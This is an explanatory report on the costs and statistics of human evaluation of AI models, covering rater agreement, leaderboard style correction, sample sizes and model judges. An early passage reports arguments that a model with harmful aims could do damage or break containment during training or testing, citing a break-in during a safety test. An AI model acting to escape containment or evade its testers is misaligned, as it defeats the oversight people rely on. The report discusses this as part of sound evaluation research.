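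A developer can also start the evaluation on a checkpoint, a copy of the model that it saves partway through training. The medical developer could give its specialists a checkpoint five weeks before release and have all 1,500 comparisons in time. But if further training changed the answers, the grades would apply to a model that nobody will use. As a compromise, the panel could grade the checkpoint in full and then repeat 100 of the questions on the final version, which would take one more week. If the results differed much, the developer would have to choose between delaying the release and relying on outdated grades.

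Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the third-party evaluator Apollo Research, wants tests during training for a different reason. In a post quoted by Axios, he argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with harmful aims could do damage during training or in the developer's own tests. The break-in at Hugging Face supports his argument. It happened during a safety test, so a longer testing period before release would not have prevented it.

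Testing throughout training would also give raters months instead of days, but it would increase the total work because there would be more versions to judge. Outside testers would need months of access, and companies now sometimes give them only days. This is one argument for having them work inside the company. The developer would have to contain the model securely from the first test. Chan told Axios that earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than the people building it.

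## How far raters agree, and what their judgements miss

Suppose the medical developer waits the five weeks and gets all 1,500 comparisons. Each of its 500 questions has three verdicts, and on many, two specialists chose one answer and the third chose the other. The developer has to decide how much to trust these split verdicts.

The usual starting point is inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent raters give the same judgement. The raw percentage can mislead, because two people who hardly look at the answers will still agree on some of them. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

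kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce.

Say two doctors each judge whether 100 answers are acceptable. Each accepts 80 answers, and they give the same verdict on 80 of the 100. If each had picked 80 answers at random, they would both accept 64% of the answers (0.8 × 0.8) and both reject 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

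The score is low because the doctors often disagreed about which answers to reject. Both accepted 70 answers, both rejected 10, and they disagreed on the other 20. Each doctor rejected 20 answers in total, and the other doctor accepted half of those.

Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is. If the doctors had each accepted 50 answers and still agreed on 80, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.6. Kappas from tests with very different pass rates are therefore hard to compare, so evaluators should publish the raw counts too.

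Real physicians' results are close to the first example. HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI released in 2025, includes a set of cases in which physicians judged whether an answer met a particular criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians passed the answer 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Nearly all cases had exactly two graders, so these figures give a kappa of roughly 0.36. HealthBench itself reports lower agreement between physicians, at 55% to 75%, probably because it uses a score that counts failed criteria as heavily as the much more common passes.

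Results are similar for ordinary conversation. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) introduced UPHELD, a dataset of conversations by professional scriptwriters. At each turn, language models wrote their own versions of the next reply. Five people then judged how closely each version matched the scriptwriter's in content and style, and whether it was a reasonable thing to say. Average kappa was 0.33, and all five raters agreed on about a quarter of the items. Unanimity among five people is a strict test, though. If each rater independently had an 80% chance of giving the usual answer to a yes-or-no question, all five would agree only about a third of the time.

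Subasic and colleagues call their level of consensus moderate. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials of the psychiatric manual DSM-5, in which a kappa of 0.28 for diagnoses of major depression counted as "questionable". These labels don't mean much, but doctors evidently disagree a lot about patients as well as about AI answers.

### Three reasons for a split verdict

Some raters are careless, so their votes need screening. The operators of Compar:IA, a French government website that works like Arena, acknowledge in *compar:IA* (2026) that some users may vote without reading both answers. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had visitors compare language models that AI agents had trained, and counted a vote only if the voter had had time to read both answers. After this and other filtering, they kept 1,291 of 1,685 votes, discarding slightly more than the fifth assumed in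 the earlier cost example. They also planted comparisons in which one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of 102. Those checks catch people who click at random, but people who only skim will also pass because an off-topic answer is easy to spot.

Screening raters does little to reduce disagreement when they are conscientious. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven physicians whose grading stood out from the rest, and removing their grades lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. An inconsistent verdict also doesn't prove that the rater was careless. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who examined the same borderline breast biopsies twice agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

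Other splits come from unclear instructions or missing information. In HealthBench, a separate group of physicians labelled many of the questions by the kind of uncertainty in them. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases when a question lacked context or was ambiguous, 13.4% when the only uncertainty was in medicine itself, and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. So physicians mostly agreed on how a model should handle an open medical question, but disagreed more often when they had to guess what the patient meant.

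The remedy is to supply the missing facts and write better rubrics. In paid pilots, Subasic and colleagues found that people struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, so the researchers switched to a yes-or-no question to avoid collecting noise. But better questions and rubrics have limits. In HealthBench, the difference between clear and unclear questions explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and Borgohain and Mariathas could not account for most of the rest. They also couldn't tell how much of it came from individual physicians grading inconsistently, because no physician graded the same case twice.

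Raters can also disagree when they understand the task perfectly. One doctor may want every patient with chest pain sent to hospital, while another worries more about needless admissions. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which most disagreement had systematic causes, such as ambiguity or context, and little came from carelessness. The paper argues against settling such cases by majority vote. A majority vote turns both a 5–0 verdict and a 3–2 verdict into "acceptable", although the second answer would worry two doctors out of five.

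If raters still disagree after screening and clearer instructions, they probably have a real difference of opinion. The developer should then report the spread of views, by specialty if the split follows specialties. That takes several raters per item, which raises the cost. Ni and colleagues included an item in their high-disagreement test sets only if at least two people dissented from the majority, because a lone dissenter may have made a mistake. With two graders per case, as in most of HealthBench, a disagreement is always 1–1, so nobody can tell a mistake from a minority view.

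### What careful raters miss

Raters can agree and still be wrong. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark and colleagues asked untrained people whether a person or a language model had written a story, news article or recipe. They did no better than chance when the model was GPT-3. Brief training with instructions or examples raised accuracy to at most 55%.

Later work suggests these raters mainly lacked experience. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) recruited people who often used language models for writing and asked them to classify 300 articles. The majority verdict of five of them was wrong on only one article. Half an hour of instruction apparently can't replace months of using the models, so a developer will learn more by testing raters on a few items with known answers before hiring them than by training whoever applies.

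Most evaluations no longer mainly test whether raters can tell people from machines, but raters can misjudge facts too. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (2024), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write answers in more and less assertive tones. The tone skewed how many factual errors raters reported, making confident answers seem more accurate than they were. Experts can be misled too, as Elhassan and colleagues' harmlessness scores for the clinicians' favourite model showed.

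A good way to check whether a human evaluation is reliable is to repeat it. ReproHum, a project involving many research groups, set out to do this for published evaluations in language research. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) reported that only 13% of the papers they examined had evaluations that were practical to repeat and enough information available to do so. They then found flaws in all but one of the experiments they had selected, so the project had labs repeat standardised versions instead, with mixed results.

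Newer studies are often easier to repeat. For example, Subasic and colleagues published their labels and the exact instructions they gave raters, but their paper gives the number of dialogue turns in UPHELD as more than 30,000 in one place and 9,203 in another.

### Votes on Arena

Arena has the advantage of collecting visitor votes at scale, and much of the evidence about what sways human judges comes from those votes. Length is the best-known influence. In the first round of a similar contest run by Huang and colleagues, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. A longer answer may also be more complete, so this doesn't prove that people reward padding.

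In August 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group then behind Arena, published a correction called style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain how it works. They add a style term to the Bradley–Terry formula, where *s* is again an AI model's score:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B + g × d))

Here *d* is the difference in style between the two answers, and *g* is how strongly that difference is associated with winning. For length, *d* is the difference in length divided by the sum of the two lengths. An answer of 40 tokens (word fragments) against one of 20 gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives 0.02. The fit estimates both *g* and the models' scores from the votes, and the full version has similar terms for headers, lists and bold text.

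Length had by far the largest effect. Arena's 2024 estimate of *g* for length was about 0.25, with *d* measured in standard deviations. If two models are equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would therefore win about 56% of the time. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models at the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. The corrected ranking has been Arena's default view since May 2025. LMArena's later analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added positive tone and emoji to the correction, which lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick.

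These coefficients differ from one set of votes to another. In Huang and colleagues' first round, lists and bold text had larger estimated effects than length. In their second, length had the largest estimated effect, and they detected no effect from bold text. A developer that applies Arena's correction to its own panel's votes may therefore adjust for the wrong features.

It is also unclear whether the correction makes a ranking more accurate. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 French votes from Compar:IA, covering 116 models, to see how formatting, length, readability and variety of vocabulary related to winning. In the joint analysis, an answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning, which would turn an even match into a win rate of about 52.6%. Varied vocabulary had a somewhat stronger association with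 winning.

Small advantages add up if a model formats heavily in every answer. The full correction moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, and Mistral Large 2512 fell 33. Bold text seemed to matter more than average on health questions, although the estimates for single topics are uncertain. Bold text mattered much less when users had exchanged several messages with the models before voting. People who stay longer may focus more on content, but the comparison can't confirm this because they chose to stay and may differ from other users in other ways.

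Zilinskas and colleagues then compared the rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. The correlation with a broad capability index was 0.72 for the raw ranking, 0.70 after correcting for formatting and 0.64 after correcting for everything. The difference made by formatting is too small to mean much, but removing only bias should have raised the correlation, so these results don't support treating the corrected ranking as the true one. Better models may organise their answers better, in which case the correction removes some of their quality along with the bias, as Li and colleagues warned in 2024. Separating quality from bias requires changing the presentation at random while keeping the content the same.

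Raters don't always favour longer answers. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of role-playing, annotators followed detailed criteria and had to justify every choice, and the longer answer won only 51% of comparisons. But the median difference in length was three tokens, so length had little chance to matter. UPHELD is a better example. Its raters had instructions to mark down wordy replies, and they tended to prefer GPT-3.5 to the newer GPT-4o, apparently because GPT-4o was more verbose and less engaging. A rubric can evidently reverse the usual preference for longer answers, but its author then has to decide how long a good answer should be.

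Arena has also faced criticism over how developers use it. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. They counted 27 from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4. If a company submits ten equally good versions, luck will still put one on top. To demonstrate this, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on Arena.)

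LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that any provider may test private versions, and that the two scores were within the normal margin of error. The second point is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that picks the best of several scores is exploiting that error. The more important dispute is over the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and gave inconsistent figures, about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that the spread of scores in the simulation was arbitrary, and estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, enough to turn an even match into a win rate of 51.6%. It said the advantage disappears as new votes come in, and promised to mark some heavily pre-tested models' scores as provisional until they had 2,000 fresh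 votes.

LMArena is right that fresh votes correct a lucky score. But the private versions companies test differ from one another. Singh and colleagues also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. If a company picks the version whose tone and layout visitors like best, fresh votes will confirm the choice. LMArena considers this selection useful because it helps companies find their best models, but it is useful only if the winning version is also better in ways other than attracting votes.

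The medical developer has another reason not to rely on a public leaderboard. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found in 1.8 million Arena votes that contests between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as their scores predicted. Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard's order, but a developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one should compare the two directly.

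### Low agreement and stable rankings

Human evaluation can be worth paying for even when agreement between raters is low. Suppose that on every question, 60% of doctors would prefer the new model's answer. Two doctors chosen at random would agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), which is exactly what chance predicts, so kappa would be zero. Yet if 500 doctors each judged one question, the new model would win about 300 of the comparisons and would almost never win fewer than 250. Kappa indicates how far to trust a verdict on one item, but the developer mostly wants to know which model is better overall.

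Real rankings show some of this stability. UPHELD included two checks on its raters, a reworded copy of the scriptwriter's reply and a random reply. Despite the low kappa, raters gave the reworded replies the highest marks and the random ones the lowest. This was an easy test, and raters also agreed most on those two kinds of reply. Comparing how separate groups of voters rank real models is a harder test. Zilinskas and colleagues compared Compar:IA's French votes with Arena's overall leaderboard for the 49 models on both, and found a correlation of 0.79 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation was 0.81 when they corrected the French ranking for formatting and used Arena's style-controlled ranking, so a shared preference for formatting such as bold text can't fully explain the agreement.

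Averaging helps only with errors that differ from one rater to the next. Suppose doctors who had checked every fact would prefer the old model in 55% of comparisons, but the new model's confident tone lowers that to 45%. The developer would probably release the worse model after 100 comparisons, and almost certainly would after 10,000, while reporting a very small margin of error. The shared bias might even raise kappa, because it gives raters another reason to choose the same answer.

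To fix this, the developer has to change what the doctors see or do, because adding more raters would not help. It could give both models' answers the same layout and a similar length before the doctors see them, although this might remove useful detail. It could also have someone check the facts separately. For example, a pharmacist could check every dose in both models' answers against a reference book, and a confident tone would make little difference to the result. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), people who only had to say whether an answer matched a known correct one seldom disagreed.

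## How many items and how many raters to pay for

Chance can affect the result even with a fair layout and a good rubric. If doctors prefer the new model's answer in 55% of comparisons in the long run, it could still lose a sample of 100 by 48 to 52. More comparisons make that less likely, and the number the developer needs depends mainly on how close the two models are.

Researchers usually plan for 5% significance and 80% power. At 5% significance, a test wrongly reports a difference between two equally good models 5% of the time. At 80% power, it has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the size they planned for.

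The number of comparisons follows from the standard error, which is roughly how far a sample's result tends to fall from the true value. For n independent comparisons between closely matched models, the share of wins has a standard error of 0.5/√n. The result is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. To have an 80% chance of that, the true share must be another 0.84 standard errors away, or 2.8 in total. If δ is the gap between the true share and 50%, then:

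δ = 2.8 × 0.5/√n, so n = 1.96/δ²

(The 1.96 in the formula for n is 1.4 squared, and matches the significance threshold only by coincidence.)

A true preference of 55% therefore takes 784 comparisons to detect, and a preference of 52% takes 4,900. At the prices in the medical example, overhead included, the bills would be:

| True preference | Comparisons | Trained annotators | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
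| 60% | 196 | $1,000 | $17,000 |
| 55% | 784 | $4,100 | $68,000 |
| 52% | 4,900 | $25,000 | $425,000 |
| 51% | 19,600 | $102,000 | $1.7 million |

Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap quadruples the cost. Close competitors therefore take the most money and time to tell apart. The developer's 20 specialists make 300 comparisons a week, so they would need less than three weeks to detect a 55% preference and more than 16 weeks to detect a 52% preference. Raters also agree less about close competitors. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts compared six systems, several of them similar in quality, and agreement was substantially higher when the analysis covered only three clearly different systems.

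Wilson Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, uses the same formula with 90% power, which takes about a third more comparisons. Lee applied it to 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each on Arena. Most pairs were easy to separate, and at the median gap of 32 points from an even split, 26 votes would be enough. But six pairs were within 10 points of even, and a typical pair in that group needed about 500 votes. Lee concludes that human evaluations that find no difference are often just too small to detect one.

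He recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons to estimate the gap before committing to a budget. In his example, the new model wins 56% of 50 pilot comparisons, which implies a full study of 731. But a sample of 50 has a standard error of 7 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. If it is 70%, 66 comparisons would be enough, but if it is 50%, there is no gap to detect, however many comparisons the developer buys. A pilot this small can reveal a very large gap, but it is too imprecise to show how many comparisons a small gap would require. A safer approach is for the developer to decide what gap would change its decision and pay for enough comparisons to detect it. If it would release the new model only for a preference of at least 55%, it has no reason to pay for 4,900 comparisons.

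### More questions or more raters

The formula assumes that every comparison is independent, but the medical developer planned to have three clinicians compare the answers to each of 500 questions. Anything unusual about a question affects all three judgments, so they aren't independent. If a question is about seizures and the new model happens to be good at those, all three clinicians will probably prefer its answer.

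To allow for this, statisticians divide the variance of a single judgement (the square of its standard error) into two parts. The variance between items, b, is how much the true preference differs from question to question. The variance between raters, w, is how much people differ over the same question. If doctors agreed unanimously on every question but preferred each model on half of them, b would be 0.25 and w would be zero. If doctors split evenly on every question, b would be zero and w would be 0.25.

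With N items and K raters per item, the variance of the overall result is:

variance = (b + w/K)/N

More raters per item shrink only w, while more items shrink both parts. But items cost money too. If each one costs c0 to write and run through the models, and each rating costs c1, then:

cost = N(c0 + K·c1)

For a fixed budget, N is the budget divided by (c0 + K·c1). Putting that into the variance formula gives:

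variance × budget = (b + w/K)(c0 + K·c1) = b·c0 + w·c1 + b·c1·K + w·c0/K

Only the last two terms depend on K. One grows with K and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives the best number of raters:

best K = √(w·c0 / (b·c1))

Suppose b is 0.10, w is 0.15, a question costs $20 and a rating costs $5. The best K is √6, or about 2.4. A budget of $30,000 would then buy:

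| Raters per question | Questions | Total ratings | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1.32 |
| 3 | 857 | 2,571 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 666 | 3,330 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 428 | 4,280 | 1.64 |

On the same budget, using ten raters per question produces more than twice as many ratings as using two, but the result is less precise because the money covers fewer than half as many questions. Rough estimates of b and w are good enough for choosing K, the number of raters per question, because precision changes little near the best value. For example, using one rater per question instead of two wastes about a sixth of the budget.

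The prices matter more. If the raters are clinicians at $86.67 per comparison, the best K falls to 0.6, which in practice means one clinician per question. GDPval's tasks were expensive to prepare, which favours more raters per task. At $361 for the human version of a task and $47 for an hour of grading, the same b and w give a best K of about 3.4. Including the cost of writing and reviewing the tasks would raise it further.

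The medical developer's plan therefore looks wasteful. Having three clinicians rate each of 500 questions gives a standard error of 1.73 points, while having one clinician rate each of 1,500 questions would give 1.29 points for the same pay. The developer would need 1,000 more questions, but even at $20 per question, the same total spending would cover about 1,300 questions with one clinician each and give a standard error of 1.38 points. If the developer can't get more questions, adding raters is the only way to improve precision, and it soon stops helping. Even an unlimited number of clinicians would leave a standard error of 1.41 points on 500 questions.

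Other work also favours more items over more ratings per item when the aim is to decide which system is better. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once consistently gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a similar theoretical result for large budgets, which holds only under particular assumptions.

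The developer could also reduce b by choosing more uniform questions. Lee compared pairs of models that appeared on both Arena and MT-Bench, a test with a fixed set of questions, and found that results varied about 1.5 times as much from question to question on Arena. The median gap between models was 28.5 points on MT-Bench and 32.1 on Arena, which doesn't support his claim that fixed questions produce larger gaps. Uniform questions also narrow what the developer can conclude. If it drops all the questions about rare diseases, its result may be more precise but will no longer cover those diseases.

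With one rater per question, the developer can't estimate b and w for the next study. Adding a second and third rater to 50 randomly chosen questions would cost about $8,700 and give the developer a rough estimate of both.

### When the spread of opinion matters

One rater per item is enough when the developer only wants an average. Suppose it asks one doctor about each of 1,000 answers, and the doctors accept 75% of them. That could mean that every doctor would accept the same 750 answers and reject the other 250, or that a quarter of doctors would object to each answer. The models in these two cases are very different, but the results look the same with one rating per answer.

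A second rater on each answer would distinguish the two cases. The two raters would always agree if doctors were unanimous on each answer, and would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²) if each answer split doctors 75 to 25. But two raters are too few to estimate the share of doctors who would accept a particular answer. Even with ten, the standard error on that share is about 14 percentage points.

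In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects the best split between items and raters. They used existing sets of human labels, for example on whether social media comments were toxic, to simulate far more ratings than anyone could afford to collect. They also simulated two AI models labeling the same items. Model A gave each label as often as people did, while model B's labels contained added noise. The researchers then looked for the smallest number of ratings that could show that A's labels were closer to people's than B's were.

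They measured closeness in several ways. One was whether a model's most common label for an item matched the majority of people. Another, called total variation, compares the full proportions. If 60% of people call a comment toxic, a model that calls it toxic 95% of the time matches the majority but not the spread of opinion. With noise making up 30% of model B, the smallest successful budgets were:

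| Simulated labels | Ratings to compare majorities | Raters per item | Ratings to compare spreads | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive content | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 labels | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 labels | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

The budget here is the number of ratings, and new items cost nothing extra. That sets c0 to zero in the earlier formula, which then favours one rater per item. In the simulation, one rater per item was also best for majorities in three of the five cases, and two were best in a fourth. Comparing spreads took far more raters per item, even though new items were free, because you can't learn how people divide over one item by adding others.

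The very large numbers of raters call for some caution. At 120 raters per item, 1,000 ratings cover about eight comments, and at 240 raters per item, 250 ratings cover a single tweet. One tweet can be enough in the simulation because model B has the same share of noise on every item. A real model may label most comments well and fail on sarcasm, which a test with one tweet would almost certainly miss. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try other kinds of noise or check their results on newly collected ratings. The best number of raters also depended on the statistical criterion. For comparing spreads, it fell to between one and ten when they looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the clearest significance test.

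In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary of the research written for practitioners, Korn and Welty (2026) say that three to five raters per item are often too few, that reliable results often take more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough. This is reasonable advice for measuring the range of opinion, but it would be bad advice for a developer who only wants to know which of two models doctors prefer on average.

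The same group's earlier study of numerical ratings, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), points to higher costs. Even with 1,000 items, some comparisons needed at least 25 raters per item. At the clinicians' price, those 25,000 ratings would cost almost $2.2 million. The best split between items and raters again depended on the measure. It was better to add items when counting how often each model came closer to the human ratings, and to add raters when measuring how far each model was from the average human rating.

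The medical developer may need both kinds of evidence. It could get the overall preference from one clinician per question, then have 20 clinicians judge each of the 30 riskiest answers for safety. If one clinician in five would consider an answer dangerous, a panel of three would have only a 49% chance of including at least one who does, compared with 99% for a panel of 20. At the same 20 minutes per judgement, those 600 judgements would cost about $52,000.

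### A trial with nine successes

In an uplift trial, the developer pays for participants instead of ratings, and each participant may take weeks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran one to test whether language models help beginners do laboratory work that someone could misuse. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading language models with safety filters turned off. The participants worked on five tasks that together model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

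The trial had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants attended 37 on average, for a total of more than 22,000 hours, about nine times as many as METR's human baselines took. At an assumed $20 an hour, their pay would be about $450,000, not including the cost of a laboratory, its supplies and its staff.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Language models could therefore have cut beginners' success by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half, so the result can't establish or rule out that the models gave dangerous help.

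Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them, a gap that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. But nearly everyone failed, and the main comparison depended on nine people. At the success rate they observed without language models, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula for comparing two percentages, detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% with 80% power would take more than 300 people per group, about four times as many.

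The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to language models multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For single tasks, though not for the whole sequence, this suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely. Because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, it is weaker evidence than one they had planned in advance.

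Hong and colleagues got more out of the trial by recording how far people progressed. A larger share of the language-model group got through 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. Recording only complete success would have given almost no information about the 144 of 153 participants who failed. The researchers suggest larger pilots to get more realistic estimates of success rates, but a pilot would have to be quite large to help. If the true success rate is 6.6%, a pilot with 20 people has about a one-in-four chance of producing no successes.

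The models in the trial date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Someone would have to repeat the eight-week trial to find out whether the newer models help beginners more.

### Common errors

A common error is to treat repeated ratings of the same item as independent. With b at 0.10 and w at 0.15, the medical developer's 1,500 comparisons on 500 questions give about as much precision as 833 independent ones. If the developer analyses them as 1,500 independent comparisons, it will find a significant difference between two equally good models about 14% of the time instead of 5%. To avoid this, it can average the three verdicts on each question and analyse the 500 averages.

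Ratings by the same person are not independent either. The developer's 20 specialists would make 75 comparisons each, and some of them may favour the new model's style on every question. If this preference varies between specialists with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error rises from 1.73 to about 2.06 points. Using more specialists, with fewer questions each, would reduce this added error, but giving the same 20 specialists more questions wouldn't.

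Pandita and colleagues' simulations assume that every rating comes from a new person. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), models individual annotators and shows how much such assumptions can matter. In one case, several measures could distinguish two models with 500 ratings under one resampling method but needed 2,500 under another.

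Dropping ties is harder to notice because the significance test remains valid. Suppose doctors make 1,000 comparisons, prefer the new model in 220 and the old one in 180, and see no difference in the other 600. The new model wins 55% of the comparisons that aren't ties, which sounds like a clear advantage, but it is better in only 22% of all comparisons and worse in 18%. Most patients would get an equally good answer from either model. Lee also drops ties, and describes the result as a best case. He found that ties are concentrated in the closest comparisons, where dropping them is most misleading.

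Ties also raise the cost, because the 784 comparisons needed to detect a 55% preference must all be decisive. If 60% of comparisons end in ties, the developer must pay for 1,960, and the clinicians' bill rises from $68,000 to $170,000. The developer should let raters record ties in the pilot, and should report ties alongside wins and losses.

The most tempting error is to stop when the result looks good, especially when raters cost $200 an hour. Suppose the developer tests for significance at the end of each of the five weeks, after every 300 comparisons, and stops as soon as the new model is significantly ahead or behind. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, but across all five the developer has about a 14% chance of announcing a winner when the models are equally good, even if the comparisons are independent.

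The developer can avoid raising the chance of a false alarm by choosing the number of comparisons in advance and waiting for all of them. To keep the option of stopping early, it can set a stricter significance threshold from the start. With five equally spaced tests, a threshold of about 1.6% for each keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%. A large gap could still end the study after a week or two, which would save the developer tens of thousands of dollars in clinicians' time.

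## Using models as judges to save human ratings

A clinician's comparison costs the medical developer $86.67, and a language model can make the same comparison for a few cents. *JudgeLM* (2023), which trained a small judge to imitate a larger one, spent about $4,000 on 100,000 GPT-4 judgements, or 4 cents each. At that price, the developer's 1,500 comparisons would cost $60 instead of $130,000, and they would be ready the same day instead of in five weeks.

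Some judges cost much more because they read long outputs or reason at length before answering. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a study of what a judge needs to see, used three commercial judges and dropped a fourth, Claude Sonnet 5, because of its cost. But even a judge that cost $1 per comparison would be far cheaper than the clinicians, so the developer's main difficulty is finding out how far to trust it.

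A model judge can compare two answers or score one at a time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) described both methods and noted that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Ten models make 45 pairs, and 60 make 1,770. Scoring single answers avoids this growth, but it can miss small differences, and the scores may shift if the developer switches to another judge. The medical developer should use pairs because it has only two models to compare. It should also run each pair in both orders, because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. Running both orders doubles the price to 8 cents.

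### Correcting the judge

The developer first writes a rubric that says what makes one medical answer better than another. A model then applies the rubric to every item, and clinicians judge a random subset without seeing the model's verdicts. The subset shows how far the judge's average is off, and the developer subtracts that error:

corrected result = judge's average on all items + average of (human score − judge's score) on the subset

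Suppose the judge picks the new model's answer on 60% of 5,000 questions. On a random 500 of them, the judge picks it 61% of the time and clinicians pick it 54% of the time. The judge therefore favors the new model by 7 points more than the clinicians do, and subtracting those points from 60% gives a corrected result of 53%.

This is called a prediction-powered estimate. It works whatever the reason for the judge's error, as long as the subset is random. The developer also needs to avoid using these 500 verdicts to develop the rubric. If it rewrites the rubric until the judge matches the clinicians on those questions, the judge will look more accurate there than it is elsewhere.

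According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluations don't correct for the judge's errors. They treat the judge's output as the truth, or use fixes such as averaging over several prompts, which don't remove errors that the prompts share. The paper's own correction uses the rates at which the judge passes good and bad answers. If a judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, and passes 78% overall, then 80% of the answers are good, since 0.9 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 78%. Estimating the two pass rates also takes human labels.

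How much the judge saves depends on how closely its scores follow the human ones. The developer can give the judge a weight, λ:

corrected result = human average on the subset + λ × (judge's average on all items − judge's average on the subset)

With λ at 1, this is the same formula as before. With λ at 0, it ignores the judge. If there are n human labels and a very large number of unlabelled items, and h and g are the human's and the judge's scores, then:

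variance = (Var(h) − 2λ·Cov(h, g) + λ²·Var(g))/n

The best weight is Cov(h, g)/Var(g), which reduces the variance from Var(h)/n to Var(h) × (1 − r²)/n, where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. Each human label combined with the judge's scores therefore gives as much precision as 1/(1 − r²) human labels alone.

The medical developer needed 784 clinicians' comparisons, at $68,000, to detect a 55% preference. With a judge, it would need:

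| Correlation (r) | Agreement in an even match | One label is worth | Clinicians' comparisons | Clinicians' bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 65% | 1.1 | 713 | $62,000 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.3 | 588 | $51,000 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 2.0 | 400 | $35,000 |
| 0.9 | 95% | 5.3 | 149 | $13,000 |

The second column shows how often the judge and a clinician would pick the same answer if each chose the new model half the time. A judge with 75% agreement saves only a quarter of the labels, and a coin flip would already agree with the clinician 50% of the time. GDPval's automated grader, which agreed with experts 66% of the time, would be close to the first row.

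Disagreement among clinicians also limits the saving. In the earlier example, the variance of a single verdict was 0.25, with 0.10 from differences between questions and 0.15 from differences between doctors. A perfect judge could predict exactly what share of doctors prefer each answer, but not which doctor the developer will ask. Its r² would be 0.10/0.25, or 0.4, so one label would be worth at most 1.67 labels without a judge. This developer could achieve the results in the last two rows of the table only by having several doctors rate each question, which costs more than the judge saves.

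### When the judge is no better than the model

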